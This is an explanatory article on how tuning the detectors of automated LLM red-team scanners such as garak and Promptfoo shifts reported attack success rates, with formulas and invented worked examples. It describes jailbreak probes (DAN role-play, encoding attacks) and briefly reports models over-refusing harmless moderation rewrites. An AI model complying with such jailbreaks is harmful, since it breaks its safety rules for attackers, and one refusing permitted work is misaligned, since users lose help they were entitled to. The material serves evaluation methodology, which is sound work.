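# False-positive tuning in automated scanners and its effect on reported model safety

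## How a scanner turns model outputs into a vulnerability rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. An automated red-team scanner does this to a language model by sending it many attack prompts, such as jailbreak prompts written to make the model break its safety rules. The scanner labels each reply as a failure or not and reports the share it labeled as failures, called the attack success rate (ASR). Developers and buyers use the ASR to compare models and to decide whether to deploy one.

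The detector is the part of the scanner that labels the replies. It can mistakenly flag harmless replies or miss real failures. When harmless replies keep turning up among the flagged ones, the people who maintain the scanner usually adjust the detector to flag fewer of them, which is called false-positive tuning. This tuning also changes the ASR, even though the model under test has not changed.

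People can rarely check every reply by hand. Attacks in NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak often produce tens of thousands of replies, according to its documentation page *Understanding detectors*.

### One attempt, from prompt to percentage

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their tool, garak, to Nmap, which sends packets to machines on a network and analyses the responses. garak sends prompts to a model and analyses its replies. Each of its attack modules, called probes, is designed to trigger one kind of failure. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes.

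Suppose the probe belongs to the DAN family, whose prompts tell the model to play a character without rules called "Do Anything Now". garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* lists the parts that handle such a prompt. A harness runs the scan and starts the probe. The probe wraps its prompt in a record called an attempt and passes it to a generator, garak's name for the connection to the model under test. The generator adds the model's replies to the attempt, five per prompt by default. A detector then scores each reply for a single failure mode, and an evaluator converts the scores into hits and passes.

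The score runs from 0.0, where the detector found nothing, to 1.0, where it found a vulnerability. Garak's *Scan evaluation* explains that the default evaluator counts a score of 0.5 or more as a hit and anything lower as a pass.

The scanner then calculates the ASR by counting the replies that fail. garak's *Reading the results* describes a small 2023 run in which GPT-2 produced 20 replies to a profanity probe. One keyword detector passed 17 of them, so the failure rate was 3 in 20, or 15%. Another keyword detector, using a different word list, passed all 20. garak calculates a separate ASR for each pairing of probe and detector, and a single probe often uses more than one detector.

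Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the calculation as a formula:

ASR(E) = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it, and E is the detector, which gives 1 for a hit and 0 for a pass. (They call E the "evaluator", but in garak that word refers only to the thresholding step.) The formula includes both the model and the detector, so an ASR is always a property of the two together.

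Two detectors can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) from the same replies. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) records one DAN probe run against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, dated 10 March. The detector dan.DAN passed all 127 replies, for an ASR of 0%, while mitigation.MitigationBypass passed only 67, for an ASR of 47%. Both detectors may have worked correctly, because they look for different things. dan.DAN searches for signs that the model took on the DAN character, while MitigationBypass searches for refusal phrases and records a hit when it finds none. MitigationBypass can therefore flag a reply that ignores the character but answers the question, or one that rambles without refusing or helping. Nobody can tell how many of the 60 flagged replies were harmful without reading them.

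At the end of a run, garak writes a full report and a "hit log" of the attempts it scored as successful. It also adds a confidence interval to the attack success rate if there are at least 30 replies. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval accounts for detector errors only where garak has measured them for that detector. Otherwise, the calculation assumes the detector makes no errors.

### Three families of detector

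Keyword rules are the oldest kind of detector and take the least compute. The detector dan.DAN in garak has three trigger strings, "[DAN]", "DAN:" and "DAN Mode enabled", and counts any reply that contains one of them as a hit. MitigationBypass instead has a list of refusal phrases from ChatGPT and counts a reply as a hit if it contains none of them. Such rules are fast, and anyone can see why they flagged a reply. But Derczynski and colleagues concede that each rule catches one known pattern and does not generalise to new ones. Rules are still the norm. Erez and colleagues counted 82% of the built-in detectors in garak 0.13.2 as rule-based.

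Trained classifiers are small models that have learned a category from labelled examples. MitigationBypass detects refusals with a phrase list, but garak also offers ModernBERTRefusal, a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic samples to separate refusals from other replies. It can recognise a refusal whose wording isn't on any list, but its mistakes are harder to predict because there is no list to inspect.

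The remaining family consists of general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The Jailbreak detector in garak sends the request and the reply to a judge model, by default Llama 3 70B, with a rubric from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Under that rubric, a reply is unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request. A reply that opens with "Sure" but contains no such content counts as safe. A phrase-list detector would probably flag the same reply because it contains no refusal.

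The 0.5 threshold has little effect for some of these detectors. A keyword rule either finds its string or doesn't, and the Jailbreak judge returns exactly 1.0 or 0.0, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change nothing. A keyword rule's strictness depends on its list of strings, and a judge model's depends mostly on its rubric. garak's more general judge detector also has a confidence cutoff, which is 7 by default. Readers therefore need to know all of these settings to judge how strict a scanner was, because the threshold alone is often uninformative.

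### The error measures, on 100 replies

In this invented example, people have read 100 replies and agreed on which ones are real failures by the stated criterion. A detector has labelled the same replies.

| | Detector: hit | Detector: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless reply | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The scanner counts 24 of the 100 replies as hits, so it reports an ASR of 24%. Real failures make up 20% of the replies. This share is the true failure rate, α, also called the base rate.

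The eight harmless replies that the detector labelled as hits are false positives. The false-positive rate (FPR) is their share of all harmless replies, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of real failures that the detector caught, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The four it let through are misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of hits that are real failures, 16 out of 24, or about 67%.

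garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision and recall in the same way, with one trap in the vocabulary. On that page a "hit" is a reply that really shows the failure. In the hit log, a hit is whatever the detector flagged. The ASR counts flagged replies.

FPR and precision are easy to confuse, but precision changes with the model's failure rate even when FPR stays the same. Suppose the same detector, with 80% recall and 10% FPR, scans a safer model that fails in only 10 cases out of 100. It catches 8 real failures and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless replies. Precision drops from 67% to 47%, though the detector hasn't changed. Someone reading the hit log would find that more than half of the hits are false positives and might conclude that the detector had got worse.

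A detector's operating point is its recall and FPR at its current settings, here 80% and 10%. Changing the threshold, the word list or the rubric usually changes both numbers, and different tools have different default settings. The attack scorer in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, has a default threshold of 0.3, according to the toolkit's *Scoring attacks*. A score of 0.4 counts as a breach there but would be a pass under garak's default, although the two tools' scores do not measure quite the same thing.

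False positives have a larger effect on hit@k, one of garak's newer statistics, which gives the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a hit. garak reports it because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. With five replies per prompt and an FPR of 10%, a model that never fails would still show a hit@5 of about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the detector's mistakes were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a prompt that draws one confusing refusal tends to draw several. It would still be well above 10% unless the mistakes were almost perfectly clustered.

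### How a harmless reply becomes a hit, and a failure becomes a pass

Suppose a model answers a DAN prompt with "I won't write 'DAN Mode enabled' or pretend that I have no rules." This is a refusal, but it contains one of dan.DAN's three trigger strings, and the rule ignores the surrounding words. The response scores 1.0, the evaluator records a hit, and the ASR goes up. Erez and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a refusal that a keyword rule scores as a successful attack and a judge model correctly classifies as a refusal. MitigationBypass can also count a refusal as a hit, but it does so when it finds no match, because the model refused in words that its list lacks.

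Judge models also produce false positives, sometimes for odder reasons. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Giskard, another scanner, in which the model refused a prompt asking how to hack a school's computer system. The judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way for users to report problems, which was one of the requirements Giskard had automatically generated for a good answer.

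Their example of a miss comes from garak. The attack told the model to play a character named ANTI-DAN, and the model replied "ANTI-DAN here!" and offered its help. The detector was searching for "ANTI-DAN:", with a colon, so it did not flag the reply. The only trigger string in garak's current documentation still has the colon. The detector's stated criterion is whether the model adopts the character, and by that criterion the model failed. One could fairly object that the reply was full of talk about caution and safety and hurt nobody, but that bears on whether the criterion is sensible, not on whether the detector applies it correctly.

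### Detector false positives and model refusals

A detector false positive, in which the detector wrongly flags a harmless reply, is easily confused with a model wrongly refusing a harmless request, usually called over-refusal or false refusal. Promptfoo's *LLM False Refusal Bias*, an entry in a testing company's vulnerability database, describes models that refuse to rewrite a toxic passage in non-toxic language, which makes them useless for moderation work that needs such rewrites. Fixing over-refusal means changing the model, whereas false-positive tuning changes only the detector.

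A detector that counts every refusal as a pass cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses every request. The second model would be useless but would have a vulnerability rate of 0%.

### Tuning as maintenance

False-positive tuning is legitimate in itself. An old garak changelog entry, which Safety CLI reproduces, records a change to the module for encoding attacks, where the prompt hides its payload in a code such as Base64. The developers switched the module to "triggers", strings stored with each attempt, and noted that finer-grained detection "means fewer false positives". A hit log full of polite refusals wastes the time of whoever reads it and hides the real failures. Leaving a known fault in the detector would also overstate how unsafe the model is.

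Removing all of a scanner's false positives can leave the published ASR less accurate than removing only some of them. In the table above, removing four of the eight false positives lowers the ASR from 24% to 20%, which happens to be the true rate. Removing all eight lowers it to 16%, which is as far below the true rate as the original figure was above it, because the scanner still misses four real failures and no false positives remain to offset them. Both results assume that the new rule still catches all 16 real failures that the old rule caught.

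## How detector errors change the reported rate

In the 100-reply example, removing four false positives lowered the ASR to the true rate, and removing all eight lowered it below that rate. In a real scan, the reported ASR depends on the true failure rate α, the detector's recall (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR).

### The error formula

A detector can produce a hit by catching a real failure or by flagging a harmless reply. Real failures make up a share α of all replies and the detector catches a fraction TPR of them, which adds TPR·α to the reported rate. Harmless replies make up the other 1 − α. The detector wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those, which adds FPR·(1 − α). Together:

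expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

For the 100 replies, this gives 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24, which matches the 24% the scanner reported. The rate is called "expected" because a single scan's result will be a little above or below it by chance.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for jailbreak tests. Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect screening tests, and it can be solved for α to correct a reported rate. The derivation assumes one reply per prompt and constant error rates, but a detector's error rates can differ between models.

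Hit@k scores k replies to a prompt together, so its TPR and FPR must be the rates for that whole procedure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that selecting among many replies can amplify false positives.

### Two models under three detector settings

Suppose that model A really fails on 5% of attack attempts and model B on 40%. A team scans both with one detector at three settings. (The numbers are invented.)

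| Setting | TPR | FPR | Reported for model A (true rate 5%) | Reported for model B (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.10 | 14.3% | 44.0% |
| Tuned | 0.80 | 0.01 | 5.0% | 32.6% |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.001 | 2.6% | 20.1% |

"Lenient" here means quick to call a reply a failure. Model A's 10,000 replies include 500 real failures and 9,500 harmless replies. The lenient setting catches 475 of the failures but flags 950 harmless replies, so two thirds of its flags are false positives. The tuned setting catches 400 failures and wrongly flags 95 harmless replies. The strict setting catches 250 and wrongly flags about 10.

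Each step towards strictness lowers both reported rates. This must happen when the team raises a threshold, because a higher threshold can turn a hit into a pass but never a pass into a hit. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include this relationship in their definition of the ROC curve in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, and correct detections and false alarms rise and fall together.

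Some rule changes can move the reported rate in only one direction. For example, adding refusal phrases to the list in garak's MitigationBypass can only reduce its hits. But a rewritten rubric or retrained classifier may flag failures that the old version missed, so the reported rate can rise even though the FPR has fallen.

Lowering the reported rate can make it more or less accurate. Switching from the lenient to the tuned setting moves model A's reported rate from 9 points too high to almost exactly right, but moves model B's from 4 points too high to more than 7 points too low. The tuned detector still misses a fifth of all real failures. On model A, it misses 100 failures in 10,000 replies, but 95 false positives nearly offset them in the count. A maintainer who checked the new setting only on model A would probably conclude that the detector was fixed.

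### Recall divided by precision

There is another way to write the reported rate, which is useful when someone has checked the hits by hand. The failures that a detector catches are a share of all replies, and one can calculate that share in two ways. It is recall times the true failure rate, and it is also precision times the reported rate. Setting the two equal and dividing by precision gives:

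reported rate = α · recall / precision

On model A, the lenient setting has a recall of 95% and a precision of 33%, so it reports 2.85 times the true rate. On model B, the tuned setting has a recall of 80% and a precision of 98%, so it reports 0.815 times the true rate. Weather forecasters call this multiplier the frequency bias, which Pic and colleagues define as the number of events forecast divided by the number that occurred.

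A reviewer can estimate precision, but not recall, from a hit log, because missed failures never enter the log. False-positive tuning raises precision, and as precision approaches 100%, the reported rate approaches α times recall, which equals the true rate only if the detector catches every failure. On model B, the strict setting reports half the true rate, even though its precision is 99.7% and a reviewer could read hundreds of its hits without finding a mistake.

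Real judges can differ more than these invented settings. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so by the identity its reported rate would be about 1.17 times the true rate. Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model, had a higher precision of 0.940 but a recall of only 0.174, so its reported rate would be less than a fifth of the true rate. Gao did not tune the chat models' prompts, so better wording might have raised their recall.

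Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. By the identity, the result equals the true rate α times the judge's recall, which is close to α for the classifier but far from it for Qwen. Gao also notes that the correction is inaccurate for judges with low recall.

### The failure rate at which the errors cancel

A reported rate is exactly right when the false positives are as numerous as the misses, that is, when FPR·(1 − α) = (1 − TPR)·α. Solving for α gives the cancellation point:

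α* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

A detector overstates the failure rate of any model that fails less often than α* and understates the rate of any model that fails more often. The value of α* is 67% for the lenient setting, 4.8% for the tuned one and 0.2% for the strict one, so the lenient setting overstates the rates of both model A and model B, and the strict setting understates them. The tuned setting looks exact on model A only because that model's true failure rate, 5%, is so close to 4.8%.

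A detector that makes many errors can still give the correct count if its misses and false positives are equal in number. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that sorts 1,500 items, of which 1,000 belong to the class of interest. It misses 170 of these and wrongly includes 170 others, so it counts exactly 1,000 even though its accuracy is only 77%. If only 150 of the 1,500 items belonged to the class, the same classifier would count about 584 at the same error rates.

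Dos Reis and colleagues point out that finding the threshold at which the errors cancel requires knowing the true rate, which is the quantity being measured. They also show that the error grows linearly as the true rate moves away from the cancellation point, and illustrate this with a classifier that tells two mosquito species apart from flight data. For the tuned setting, the error is 0.21 points for every point of distance from 4.8%. Model B's true rate is 35 points above that, so its reported rate is 7.4 points too low.

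Judge errors distort accuracy scores in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. These errors cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 75%. Models below that level score too high and models above it score too low, so the gap between better and worse models looks smaller than it is.

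### Safe models and vulnerable models

False positives matter much more for model A because only harmless replies can trigger them, and model A gives 19 harmless replies for every failure, while model B gives only 1.5. Adding one percentage point to the FPR raises model A's reported rate by 0.95 points, while adding one point to recall raises it by 0.05. For model B, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Once the FPR is small, most detector errors on model B are misses. In 10,000 replies from model B, the detector at its tuned setting misses 800 failures and wrongly flags only 60 harmless replies.

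Dividing the error formula by α shows how far each kind of error can go:

reported rate / true rate = TPR + FPR·(1 − α)/α

*Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) gives the same expression for solar flares, which are also rare on most days. The first term can't exceed 1, so misses can lower the reported rate by at most the true rate. The second term has no upper limit because (1 − α)/α keeps growing as failures become rarer.

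Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a case of this kind at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If such content accounts for 0.1% of views, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged views false detections. With a recall of 0.90, the measured rate is then 90% too high. Lowering recall to 0.50 would reduce that relative error by 40 percentage points, at any base rate. These figures come from the formula because Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential. A similar error occurs when a scanner tests a well-defended model. If the model fails once in a thousand attempts, even the strict setting, with an FPR of 0.1%, produces a reported rate about 1.5 times the true rate.

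A very low reported rate may also come from a detector that misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checks AI agents handling transactions. The judge's recall was around 0.2, and on one data set it reported no defects. The paper concludes that this 0% alone puts no limit on the true rate.

That conclusion depends on whether the judge's recall of 0.2 held on that data set. If it did, and the set was large, finding nothing would be good evidence that there were few defects. But a judge with such low recall may well miss whole kinds of failure, and those could make up most of the failures in a data set.

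### Ratios and gaps between models

People often use scanners to compare two models, and one might hope that a detector's errors would then drop out. Some do. It helps to rearrange the error formula:

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

The FPR is a floor under every reported rate. Under the lenient setting, a model that never failed would still score 10%. This floor affects the ratio between two models differently from the gap between them:

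| Setting | Model B's rate divided by model A's | Model B's rate minus model A's | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8.0 | 35.0 points | |
| Lenient | 3.1 | 29.8 points | 0.85 |
| Tuned | 6.6 | 27.7 points | 0.79 |
| Strict | 7.7 | 17.5 points | 0.499 |

Adding the same floor to a small number and a large one brings their ratio closer to 1. With no false positives there is no floor, so each reported rate is TPR·α, and the TPR cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The strict setting comes close to this and keeps the ratio almost intact, but the rates themselves are wrong. A reader would correctly conclude that B fails nearly eight times as often as A, but would also wrongly conclude that B fails one time in five. In a scan of 300 replies, the strict setting would also find only about eight failures for model A, too few for a stable ratio.

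Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, work out the ratio for medical studies that compare two groups of patients. If R is the true ratio and α_A is the true rate in the group with the lower rate, then:

expected ratio = R − (R − 1) / (1 + α_A·(TPR/FPR − 1))

The ratio between two models' reported rates depends on the detector only through TPR/FPR, which is 9.5 for the lenient setting, 80 for the tuned one and 500 for the strict one. It also depends on the safer model's true rate, so a detector that preserves the true ratio between two fairly vulnerable models may push it toward 1 for two safe ones.

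A clinical trial shows how large the effect can be. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire to classify whether each man had recovered normal function. The questionnaire had a recall of 97% and an FPR of 12%. Based on its results, 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group had recovered, a ratio of 3.47. After correction for the questionnaire's errors, the rates were 43% and 2%, and the ratio was 18.84. Nearly everyone who seemed to recover on placebo was probably a false positive. The corrected ratio is unreliable because it rests on a corrected count of fewer than three men, but the uncorrected ratio was clearly much too small.

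Even a much lower FPR can distort an estimate. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated vaccine studies and measured how far the estimated odds ratio, which is related to the plain ratio, was from the true one. With no false positives and the same recall in both groups, the median error was at most 3%. With an FPR of 1%, it ranged from 8% to 38%, although recall also differed between the groups at both ends of that range.

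In a subtraction, by contrast, the floor disappears. What remains is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR:

expected gap = (TPR − FPR)·(α_B − α_A)

If the detector's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate, and both rates are the same for both models, the expected gap between the models' reported failure rates has the right sign but is too small. The lenient setting gives the least accurate ratio but the most accurate gap, because it catches nearly all of model B's extra failures.

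Understating the gap between two versions is a problem for any rule that limits that gap. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on safety models for drug discovery, derives the same shrinkage and warns that ignoring it can make a test for ruling out a material difference too easy to pass. Suppose a developer blocks any new version whose measured ASR is more than 5 points above the old version's. If the true failure rate rises by 8 points, the tuned setting shows a rise of 6.3 points and the rule blocks the release, but the strict setting shows a rise of 4.0 points and the release goes ahead.

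### Why accuracy does not settle the direction

Developers often describe a detector by its accuracy, the share of all replies that it labels correctly. Two settings with similar accuracy can shift the reported failure rate in opposite directions. On model B, the lenient setting is 92.0% accurate and overstates the failure rate by 4 percentage points, while the tuned setting is 91.4% accurate and understates it by 7.4 points.

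Accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and misses, but the error in the reported rate depends on the difference between them. In 10,000 replies from model B, the lenient setting produces 600 false positives and 200 misses, so the reported rate is 4 points too high. The tuned setting produces 60 false positives and 800 misses, so the rate is 7.4 points too low. An accuracy of 90% guarantees only that the reported rate is within 10 points of the true rate, so model B's reported rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time and the true rate is 50%. The reported rate is 46% or 60%, depending on the mix of errors.

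Knowing the true failure rate narrows the range of possible reported rates somewhat. Model A fails in 5 of every 100 replies, so a detector that misclassifies 10 of those 100 replies must make at least 5 false positives, and its reported rate will lie between 5% and 15%. But high accuracy is easy to reach on a model that rarely fails. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on model A, better than the lenient setting's 90.3%, but would report a failure rate of zero.

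## Choosing how strict the detector should be

A strict detector needs a lot of evidence before it labels a reply as a failure. Maintainers can make a detector stricter or better informed in several ways, which affect recall differently.

| Change | Effect on recall |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| Narrow the pattern that triggers a hit | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
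| Rewrite the judge's rubric | Can move it either way |
| Give the judge examples of acceptable output | Lowers it if the judge applies them too broadly |
| Describe the application to the judge | Can raise it |
| Re-check hits with a second model | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| Have people review the hits | Lowers it only if they dismiss real failures |

### Thresholds and patterns

Raising the threshold can only remove hits. Whether those hits were false positives depends on what the middle of the scale means. The judge in Strands Agents gives 0.3 to a partial success, in which the model leaked something helpful but stopped short of the attack's goal. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags none of these replies, which removes false positives if the criterion is full compliance but lowers recall if it covers any leak.

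String detectors in garak ignore case by default, so a search for "DAN:" would also match a line of dialogue that begins "Jordan:". A case-sensitive search avoids this false positive but misses a model that calls itself "Dan:". MitigationBypass flags replies that contain no known refusal phrase, so the same change would make it flag more refusals, because fewer would match its list.

garak's switch of its encoding attacks to triggers is a real case of a narrowed pattern. The model fails these attacks if it decodes the hidden payload and repeats it. Derczynski and colleagues made the switch in the second half of 2023 to reduce false positives, but the changelog that Safety CLI reproduces gives no figures and doesn't mention recall.

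The main detector for these attacks, DecodeMatch, now requires an exact decoding, according to garak's reference page. A model that decodes a whole sentence but gets one letter wrong therefore passes. Another detector, DecodeApprox, accepts partial decodings and would catch many of these replies. But it is an optional extra that garak's core configuration leaves off, so a default scan uses only DecodeMatch.

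Vendors can retune trained classifiers by releasing a new version. Lapine (2026) announced an update to CrowdStrike's AIDR, which screens prompts for attacks. The update reduced false positives on prompts containing words such as "ignore" and improved detection of attacks disguised with emojis or zero-width spaces. Retraining can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once. The update took effect automatically, so a customer comparing results from before and after March 2026 might not know that the detector had changed.

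### Telling a judge what to accept

A judge model may flag a harmless reply because it lacks information about the application's purpose. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, a guide to the company's red-team scanner, recommends describing the application in detail. A one-line description such as "This is a company chatbot for employees" doesn't establish whether a reply about vacation days is a leak. The guide's longer description lists what a basic employee may see, such as HR policies and the company's history, and what they may not, such as other employees' information and upcoming acquisitions.

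A good description can also raise recall, because a judge that hasn't been told acquisitions are secret might pass a reply that names the next acquisition. But Promptfoo also uses the description to write its attacks, according to its *Red team Configuration*, so a better description can raise the reported rate by producing better attacks. To measure the effect on the detector alone, a team would have to rescore the old replies with the new description.

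Promptfoo's guide uses "false positive" unusually broadly, to mean a test marked as a pass that should have been a fail "or vice versa", so the term covers both misses and false alarms. If a Promptfoo user reports halving the number of false positives, readers can't tell from that alone whether the ASR should have gone up or down. Promptfoo's scores also run in the opposite direction from garak's, with 0 for a complete jailbreak and 1 for a clean pass.

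Users can also change the rubric directly. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* gives the example of a financial assistant that has to discuss investment funds. The added guidance instructs the judge to pass factual information about funds and to fail a reply only if it gives specific investment advice. This guidance overrides the default rubric wherever the two conflict. The word "only" is risky because a judge that took it literally would pass a reply with invented fund fees, even if the default rubric would have failed it.

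Examples given to the judge carry a similar risk. In Promptfoo, each example consists of an output, a verdict, a score and a reason. If a team adds only harmless replies that the judge wrongly flagged, its examples give the judge reasons to pass replies but none to fail them. Promptfoo's own examples for one type of attack include both a refusal marked as a pass and the reply "I've booked your flight to Paris" marked as a fail.

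Some rubric changes also change what counts as a failure. The Refusal judge in garak flags any attempt to answer the attack prompt, while the Jailbreak judge flags only harmful content. Switching from Refusal to Jailbreak would lower the ASR, partly because the definition of failure is narrower. The switch changes the true failure rate α as well as the detector's errors, so the two ASRs measure different things.

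### Reviewing only the hits

A team can also leave the detector as it is and check its hits, by hand or with another model, before reporting them. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a scanner for exposed credentials with an added step in which a model checks each suspected secret in context. Promptfoo lets users read the judge's reasoning for each result and change the verdict.

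Suppose a scan makes 1,000 attempts and the model fails in 50 of them. The detector has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 harmless replies, which makes 135 hits and an ASR of 13.5%. Reviewers who make no mistakes then remove all 95 false positives. The team reports a failure rate of 4% with 100% precision, and nobody reviews the 10 failures that the detector missed.

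In this case, review reduces the error from 8.5 percentage points to 1. With a more vulnerable model, review can make the rate less accurate. If the model fails in 400 of the 1,000 attempts, the same detector flags 320 failures and 60 harmless replies, giving a reported rate of 38%, which is 2 points too low. Removing the 60 false positives lowers the rate to 32%, which is 8 points too low. For this detector, perfect review moves the reported rate further from the true rate whenever the true rate is above 20%.

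If reviewers make no mistakes, the reported rate after review equals α times recall, so a team that plans to read every hit should start with a lenient detector, which has higher recall. Model A, from the earlier example, fails in 500 of 10,000 replies, or 5%. At the lenient setting, reviewers would read 1,425 hits and confirm 475, a rate of 4.75%. At the tuned setting, they would read 495 hits and confirm 400, a rate of 4%. The lenient setting gives the more accurate rate, but reviewers would have to read 930 more replies.

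A second model will also make mistakes. Suppose it confirms 95% of the 40 real failures in the 1,000-attempt scan and 10% of the 95 false positives. About 48 hits remain, so the reported rate is 4.8%. This is closer to the true 5% than perfect review would get, but only because the remaining false positives partly offset the missed failures. Overall recall has dropped from 80% to 76%. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can instead have several judge models grade every answer independently and then combine their grades. Depending on how the grades are combined, this can also recover failures that one judge missed.

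Relying only on the hit log also skews later tuning. The log leaves out misses, so maintainers have many reasons to make the detector stricter and none to loosen it. garak's full report includes the replies that passed, but in the 1,000-attempt scan, a reviewer would have to read about 87 of them to find one miss.

### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on what people will do with the hits. Suppose that a reply has a probability p of being a real failure, that a false positive costs C_FP and that a miss costs C_FN. Flagging the reply has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, because the cost arises only if the reply is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

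p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the team should flag every reply with more than a 10% chance of being a failure. The cutoff rises to 90% if a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss.

This rule works for a queue of findings that people review one by one, because each mistake has its own consequences. But in a reported rate, false positives and misses offset each other.

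In another invented scan of 1,000 replies, 50 each have an 80% chance of being a failure, 100 each have a 20% chance, and 850 have no chance. The expected number of failures is 60, or 6%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false positive | Cutoff for p | Hits | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as high | 0.10 | 150 | 15% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 50 | 5% |
| One ninth | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

Each cutoff is the best one for a team that weighs errors that way, but none of them gives the right rate. Adding up the probabilities gives the right count, 50 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 60, and therefore the right rate. A team that keeps the scores can use a cutoff for its queue and estimate the rate from the scores.

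Both calculations need scores that are true probabilities, meaning that about 20% of replies scored 0.2 are failures. Scanner scores often aren't. A score of 0.3 in Strands Agents stands for a partial success, and a keyword rule can give only 0 or 1. Scores that are accurate probabilities for one model will also usually be too high for a model that fails less often. And if a detector scores failures no higher than harmless replies, no threshold can separate the two.

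### garak's F1 scores

garak's developers test detectors on replies with known labels, which come partly from people and partly from a group of language models. garak ranks the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Detectors with an F1 above 0.8 are rated "Excellent". The lower tiers are "Good" (above 0.6), "Moderate" (above 0.4), "Poor" (above 0.2) and "Critical". The ratings use F1 because a detector can score well on precision while finding very few failures, or on recall while raising too many false alarms.

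Two detectors with the same F1 can report very different failure rates, because the reported rate is the true rate times recall divided by precision. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 reports 0.67 times the true rate, while one with those values swapped reports 1.5 times the true rate. If 20% of the replies are failures, the two detectors report about 13% and 30%, yet both have an F1 of 0.72, so garak would rank them equally and call both "Good". An F1 just above 0.8 allows almost the same spread, because a detector can reach it with perfect precision and a recall of about 0.67, or the reverse.

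The tier also depends on how common failures are in the test data. Garak's sample metrics entry shows a detector with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.85. The detector wrongly flags 25% of harmless replies, which is its FPR. These values fit a data set in which about half of the replies are failures. On a model that fails in 5% of attempts, the same detector would report a failure rate of 28%. Its precision would be 0.16 and its F1 would be 0.27, which is "Poor". Readers judging a reported rate should therefore use the recall and FPR in the metrics file, not the tier.

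Small test sets make the tiers uncertain too. If there are at least 50 labelled replies, garak resamples them 10,000 times to calculate a confidence interval for F1. In the sample entry, which has 100 replies, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.91, so it includes scores in both the "Good" and "Excellent" tiers.

garak's documentation cautions that F1 may mean little for keyword detectors such as dan.DAN. A low score may only show that some failures don't contain the strings the rule looks for, even though the rule works as designed. That is fair to the rule's author, but the reported rate leaves out those failures all the same.

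### Precision first or recall first

Some security teams care most about precision. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) argues for this priority, using a test based on the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a community-maintained list of security risks. Maiorano set up four simple test servers: one with no defences, one with only a refusal filter, one with only usage limits and one with a full set of defences. A scanner ran 17 attack probes from five OWASP categories against each server.

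This gave 20 combinations of server and category, and Maiorano had recorded in advance which ones should produce findings. The scanner found something in 9 of the 12 combinations expected to produce findings and in none of the other 8, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75. Maiorano argues that security managers care about precision because they treat a scanner that often raises false alarms as noise. On this view, flagging the three missed combinations would mean reporting attacks that never succeeded, which would lower precision for no practical benefit.

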